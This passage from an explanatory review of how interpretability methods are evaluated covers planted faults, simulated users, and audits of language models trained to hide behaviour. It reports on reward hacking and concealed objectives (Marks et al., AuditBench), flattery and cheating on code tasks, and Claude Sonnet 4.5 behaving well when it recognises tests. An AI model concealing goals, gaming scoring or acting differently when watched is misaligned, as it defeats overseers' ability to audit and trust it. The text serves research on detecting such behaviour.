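To use the framework, researchers need test cases in which they know the true state. Guo and colleagues knew it in the simulated audit because they had trained both models, but someone auditing a company's model usually doesn't. With the hospital data, they had to infer the disease from blood tests and the doctors' decisions from written reports.

They also need a utility function, and the results can depend heavily on it. The table shows how the X-ray sign's value to the ideal agent changes when only the score for not ordering a biopsy changes.

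| Score for no biopsy | Baseline | Best score with the sign | Theoretic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

The doctor should biopsy everyone if missing the disease is bad enough, and no one if a needless biopsy is bad enough. In both cases the sign doesn't affect the decision, so an explanation that pointed it out wouldn't either. Doctors may reasonably disagree about the right score, and Guo and colleagues note that doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients.

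For researchers who can't choose one utility function, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value under many and reporting the lowest. But the lowest value over all possible functions is zero, because some functions make one action so attractive that no information would change the decision. Researchers therefore have to limit the range to functions that someone might defend, which again requires judgement. The approach works better for comparing two explanations. If the ideal agent does at least as well with one explanation as with the other under every utility function, the first is at least as informative for any decision about the same state.

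Participants also need to know how their decisions will be scored. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way, but only 10 of the 39 had given any group of participants enough information to identify the best decision. Participants without that information have to guess how they will be judged, and different people guess differently. Hullman and colleagues add that researchers should compare people's decisions with the best decision available at the time, not with what happened afterwards, since taking an umbrella can be the right decision even if it stays dry.

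According to Jessica Hullman's *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, participants need to know at least the possible actions and states, the prior, and the scoring rule. The simulated audit did not meet this standard because its prompt gave Qwen3-14B the texts and asked for a yes or no, but left out the prior (how common toxic models were) and the scoring rule.

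Asking people for a probability as well as a decision can show where they go wrong. If a doctor gives a patient with the sign a 65% chance of having the disease but orders no biopsy, the doctor has the right information and hasn't acted on it. An estimate of 40% would mean the doctor never got the information. The probabilities need to be scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives people their highest expected score when they report what they believe.

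Some benefits of an explanation may not fit into any score. A reader of Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. The counsellor explains that the physics department mistreats women, and the student enrols out of indignation. If the score is her expected regret, the explanation made her decision worse, but she may care more about standing up to the department. Hullman replied that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers have specified the decision problem wrongly. In such cases, the explanation may reveal that the score left something out.

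## What can be measured in place of the proxies?

Researchers often lack the scoring rule or the test cases that the decision-theoretic framework requires, or want some evidence before they recruit participants. The table lists more practical ways to test explanations.

| Approach | What researchers do | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria weighted by purpose | Score an explanation on several properties and weight each by its importance to the purpose | Measuring every property | Whether the weights and measurements are right |
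| Simulated users | Train a program to do the task with each explanation | Cases with known answers | What people overlook or misread |
| Planted flaws | Build a fault into a model and see whether people find it | Training faulty models, recruiting people | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| Audits of hidden behaviour | Train a model to conceal a behaviour and have auditors look for it | Training many models, auditing each repeatedly | Behaviour that nobody planted |
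| Practical test tasks | Compare methods based on explanations with simpler ones | Doing the task with every method | Benefits that the task doesn't reveal |

### Weighting the criteria by purpose

The easiest option is to keep the proxies but choose between them according to the purpose. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) listed 12 possible properties of an explanation and six purposes it might serve. They asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers, recruited for their experience with investments, to rate the importance of each property for each purpose from 1 to 5. Each expert answered about one of five applications, such as lending or medical diagnosis. The experts' ratings differed significantly by purpose but not by application. These are some of the averages for both groups together.

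| Property | Judging what an AI can do | Supporting a decision | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Complete | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Open about its own limitations | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights:

suitability = Σ (importance of a property) × (explanation's score on that property)

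Suppose method A scores 0.8 for faithfulness, 0.7 for completeness and 0.4 for ease of understanding, while method B scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. For auditing, A's weighted total is 4.66 × 0.8 + 4.28 × 0.7 + 3.60 × 0.4 = 8.2, and B's is 7.8. For supporting decisions, A's total is 7.3 and B's is 7.5, so B ranks higher.

The margins are narrow because people rated most properties as fairly important, so a small measurement error could reverse either result. A weighted sum also lets clarity make up for inaccuracy, which an auditor would not want. Some of the measurements don't exist yet. People rated it very important that an explanation convey the model's uncertainty, but Liao and colleagues know of no established way to measure this. They suggest testing whether people can tell from an explanation that a prediction is uncertain. This test would probably suit decision support better than asking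 people to predict the model's output.

The weights are also only opinions about what would help. In the experiment on meals, people who judged the meals themselves preferred the explanation style with which they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings may not match how people behave when they use an explanation.

### Simulated users

Researchers can also test an explanation on a task without recruiting anyone, as *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes. They choose a question that the explanation should help answer and collect cases with known answers, each containing exactly what a person would see. They train a program to answer the question from this information, once with each kind of explanation and once with none. Then they compare the programs' accuracy on new cases and test the most promising explanations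 in a study with people.

The researchers tried this with three questions: what a model will output, whether its output will rise if a certain feature rises, and whether its training data had a fault. They created the fault by replacing the ages of 10% of high earners with the average age, as someone might when filling in missing values. They took the human results for the first question from an earlier study and recruited 80 people for each of the other two. The table shows the programs' accuracy followed by people's. Anchors explains an output with a rule that is enough to produce it, and a GAM is a simple model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

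| Explanation | Predicting the output | Effect of raising a feature | Detecting faulty data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 100% / 81.9% | 99.7% / 69.4% | 75.9% / 48.0% |
| SHAP | – | 64.9% / 41.4% | 100% / 67.4% |
| GAM | – | 63.5% / 45.7% | 100% / 64.4% |
| Anchors | 93.7% / 75.8% | – | – |
| None | 88.7% / 70.7% | 60.3% / 48.6% | 67.3% / 40.7% |

In both new studies, the explanations that did best in simulation were the ones that significantly helped people. The best method depended on the task, which a single ranking of explanation methods would have hidden. LIME was by far the best guide to the effect of raising a feature's value but did little to reveal faulty data, while SHAP did the reverse.

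People were much less accurate than the programs, and small differences did not carry over to them. SHAP made the program slightly better at predicting the effect of raising a feature, but people did slightly worse with it than without it. The researchers therefore treat the simulation as a measure of how much relevant information an explanation contains, much like Guo and colleagues' independent value, not of how much people will get from it.

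Simulations can also help researchers design a study. The program detected faulty data only 63.2% of the time when given the SHAP explanation of a single case, but it was almost always right when given explanations of 100 cases. The researchers therefore showed people charts that summarised 1,000 explanations.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used programs to simulate the online shop's fraud analysts. The programs' dollar regret was 9.7% with only the risk score, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP and 10.3% with LIME. None of the explanations made a significant difference, which matches the result for the real analysts. Martin and colleagues see this as initial evidence in favour of simulations.

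It is weak evidence, because two tests can both find nothing for different reasons. The analysts may have ignored or misread the explanations. The programs, like Guo and colleagues' ideal agent, may have had little to gain from explanations computed from information they already had. The programs also did not decide like the analysts, since their output predicted the analysts' decisions on single purchases no better than the risk score did, with AUROCs of about 0.7 for both.

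Martin and colleagues also used the simulation to test a design in which analysts would see only the risk score and the six features in the explanation, instead of all 112. The programs' regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%) but rose to 15.2% with LIME. Testing a design on programs first takes little effort, but only a study with analysts could show whether they would work faster without making more mistakes.

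### Planted flaws

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's faults, so it's hard to tell how many of them an explanation helps people find. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they trained a classifier on photos in which all the wolves had snow behind them.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in an image classifier by altering a small share of its training data. For example, the classifier learned to apply the label "bullfrog" to almost any picture with a certain smiley emoji pasted on, "cicada" to some pictures containing a fork, and "ruler" to piggy banks with the texture of jellybeans.

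One study tested 16 heat map methods on pictures with a pasted trigger, such as an emoji, and measured how well each map matched the trigger's location. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using the classifier. Even a good score may overstate a map's usefulness, because an engineer who already had such a picture would probably notice the emoji without help. An accurate map could also score poorly, for example if the classifier relied only on the emoji's eyes and the map marked only the eyes.

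Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that need no examples of the fault, because they construct images that provoke a chosen output. For each method, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people succeed more than half the time, and none was generally successful with textures. A further 100 people saw the images from all nine methods and did better than any other group, but the difference was not significant. The researchers also replaced people with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, which did worse and was less consistent.

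An engineer working on a real network would not have a list of eight possible answers to choose from. Casper and colleagues also note that networks tend to learn planted faults very strongly, which may make them easier to find than natural ones. Poor results on such an easy test seem more informative than good ones would have been. But because they used only 12 faults and one survey format, Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly failure on their test counts against a method.

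### Models trained to hide something

Language models allow a harder test, because researchers can train them to deny the fault. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its training scored answers, and to conceal it. Four teams of auditors looked for the objective without being told what it was, and three found it. Such audits can therefore succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to show which tools helped. A team also can't repeat the audit once it knows the objective.

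Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test repeatable in *AuditBench* by using a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents that described it, and combined each with two methods of training the model not to confess (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). The auditor could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It audited every model 16 times with each tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

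With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another language model to write many varied openings and collected the audited model's continuations, without looking inside the model. The most successful version, which presented the openings as plain text instead of chat messages, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations sometimes helped, but never as much as this version. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, as steered models often produced confessions to faults they did not have, which led the auditor to pursue false leads.

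Sparse autoencoders made little difference on average, but they helped with one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. In models that had learned this behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, features about regulation led the auditor to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. With the varied openings, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

When developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour, a proxy that was easier to measure than usefulness to the auditor. Tools that did well on this test did not always help the auditor. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems, and one of its active features represented the format of programming competitions. The auditor saw this but asked general questions about puzzles and code. In this direct comparison,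 the proxy failed to predict usefulness, although a more capable auditor might have followed up the clue.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The plain-text tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents, probably because the tool made them continue documents like those in their training. On models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing it, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 lowered it. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that has developed a hidden goal by itself.

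Natural behaviour may be harder to explain than any kind of planted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of tool that had all helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour, and found that the tools' descriptions of activations did not help an observer predict the effect of editing a prompt. The result was the same with observers from three developers, and after another language model had worked overnight to improve the set-up. The approach is affordable, at $1 to $2 for each behaviour investigated, but it differs from an audit. The observer was given the behaviour and had to judge what would change it, whereas an auditor has to discover the behaviour. The tools may have failed because of this difference and not because the behaviour was natural.

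Another risk is that the answer is already public. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a system that explains the roles of a model's components and appeared competitive with human experts on six tasks from the literature. But a language model can reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing, and the experts' explanations can be subjective or incomplete. The 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* are now public too, so future auditors may have been trained on the list.

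### Concrete and tested actions

Finding a fault is useful only if someone acts on it. Orgad and colleagues judge interpretability research by its actionability, meaning the decisions it makes possible. They describe two dimensions of actionability. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, and validation is how well someone has tested whether the action helps.

For the wolf classifier, the claim "heat maps could make classifiers safer" is neither concrete nor validated. The proposal "add photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass to the training data" is concrete but not validated. To validate it, an engineer would have to retrain the classifier with those photographs, measure its errors on new ones, and check whether adding any varied set of photographs would work just as well.

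Researchers following their checklist state the problem they want to solve, say who will act on the findings, propose an action, carry it out, and test it on large models and real data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion to the paper, gives an example of a clear goal. A researcher could ask why a model makes up answers to medical questions and whether knowing this can reduce the number of false answers, rather than just aim to analyse attention patterns.

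The last item on the checklist is a set of criteria for success. The method should beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, work in other settings, leave the model's other abilities intact, and produce explanations that help their intended users. The first criterion is probably the hardest to meet, judging by the results on steering with sparse autoencoders. Someone who uses a classifier's internals to stop it relying on gender, for example, should check whether deleting gendered words from the training texts works equally well. Orgad and colleagues cite a success in robotics, where researchers traced a robot's performance to individual training demonstrations, removed the harmful ones, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

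Orgad and colleagues also argue that practical success is evidence that an insight is real. Appearances can mislead, since some heat maps look just as convincing for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, as for a trained one (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018). An explanation is harder to dismiss as an illusion if it lets someone repair a model when simpler methods fail.

The framework exposes vague claims better than it compares explanations. It has no common scale, and a strict test of whether people would have made the same decision anyway needs a comparison group. When the intended users are doctors or fraud analysts, that means running the kind of study researchers hoped proxies would let them avoid. Even researchers who sympathise with the aim find it hard to meet. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who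 found the work insufficiently actionable.

### Google DeepMind's test tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a similar standard in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Its researchers now start from a long-term goal related to the safety of advanced AI and choose a measurable task on today's models to track progress towards it. They use a task only if success would convince them that they had come closer to the goal. They try simple methods first, whether or not these involve the model's internals.

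Their main example is Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) emphasises that this simple technique worked better than more complex ones, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the researchers did not need a full account of how the model recognises tests. The 8% may not be the rate in ordinary use, because changing the activations could have affected the model in other ways, but the increase gave Anthropic a good reason not to trust the 0%.

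The team regrets not working this way earlier. It says it learned far more from trying sparse autoencoders on practical tasks than from the reconstruction scores it relied on for much of 2024.

### Objections to test tasks

A test task, which the team calls a "proxy task", is still a proxy. People who optimise for it may find shortcuts unrelated to the goal, such as detecting harmful requests by their formatting. The team's remedy is to keep looking for such shortcuts and to replace any task that no longer tracks the goal. However, the goal concerns future models, so nobody can check directly when a task has stopped tracking it. A test task still has an advantage over a faithfulness score, because its result may be useful even if the task does not track the goal. For example, Anthropic needed to know how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it does not classify the situation as a test, regardless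 of what this implies about later models.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that success on a test task is informative only if the method has found something that also matters outside the task. To show this, researchers would have to rule out other internal explanations that work equally well on the task but fail on the real goal. In *AuditBench*, for example, the plain-text tool would have looked excellent if the researchers had tested only models trained on documents.

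Orgad and colleagues answer part of this objection by requiring methods to work across different models and settings. Varied tests can expose many shortcuts even if nobody understands the mechanism, just as testing on the other models in *AuditBench* revealed the limits of the plain-text tool. But these tests miss any shortcut that works in every setting someone thought to include.

Other critics worry about research whose benefits would not show up on any current task. A commenter on the team's announcement argued that open-ended curiosity drives many important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. These examples show that useful theories can begin without a practical goal, but not how often this happens, because few people remember the theories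 that led nowhere.

Neither group of proponents wants to stop such research. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is necessary and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. Google DeepMind's team still sees a place for curiosity-driven projects, as long as researchers eventually test their findings on a task. It also says work on complete reverse-engineering should continue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the pragmatic approach as one of six orientations in the field and says none is best for every purpose.

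*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues that this compromise is unstable. It distinguishes two measures of success, understanding a model and improving a chosen result. A test task compares researchers who do the extra work of studying a model's internals with people who skip it. The projects that survive will be those that improved the result, whether or not anyone learned from them. The post recommends committing either to understanding the model or to improving the result.

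Google DeepMind's team has largely accepted the second option. It says its work is no longer really mechanistic interpretability and the name does not matter. If prompting solves a safety problem, the team would rather use prompting. This is a good answer for an engineer with a problem to solve, but it doesn't address the worry that test tasks will determine which research gets done. A finding about how models work can be true and important years before anyone can use it to beat a simple alternative on any task.

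The post predicts that its main example, the natural language autoencoder, will fail by both standards. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and the description can mention things that the activation does not contain. An auditor might therefore read that a model suspects it is being tested when it does not. The auditor can catch some of these errors by removing the signs of a test from the prompt and checking whether the model behaves differently, although a model that suspected a test and behaved normally anyway would show no change.
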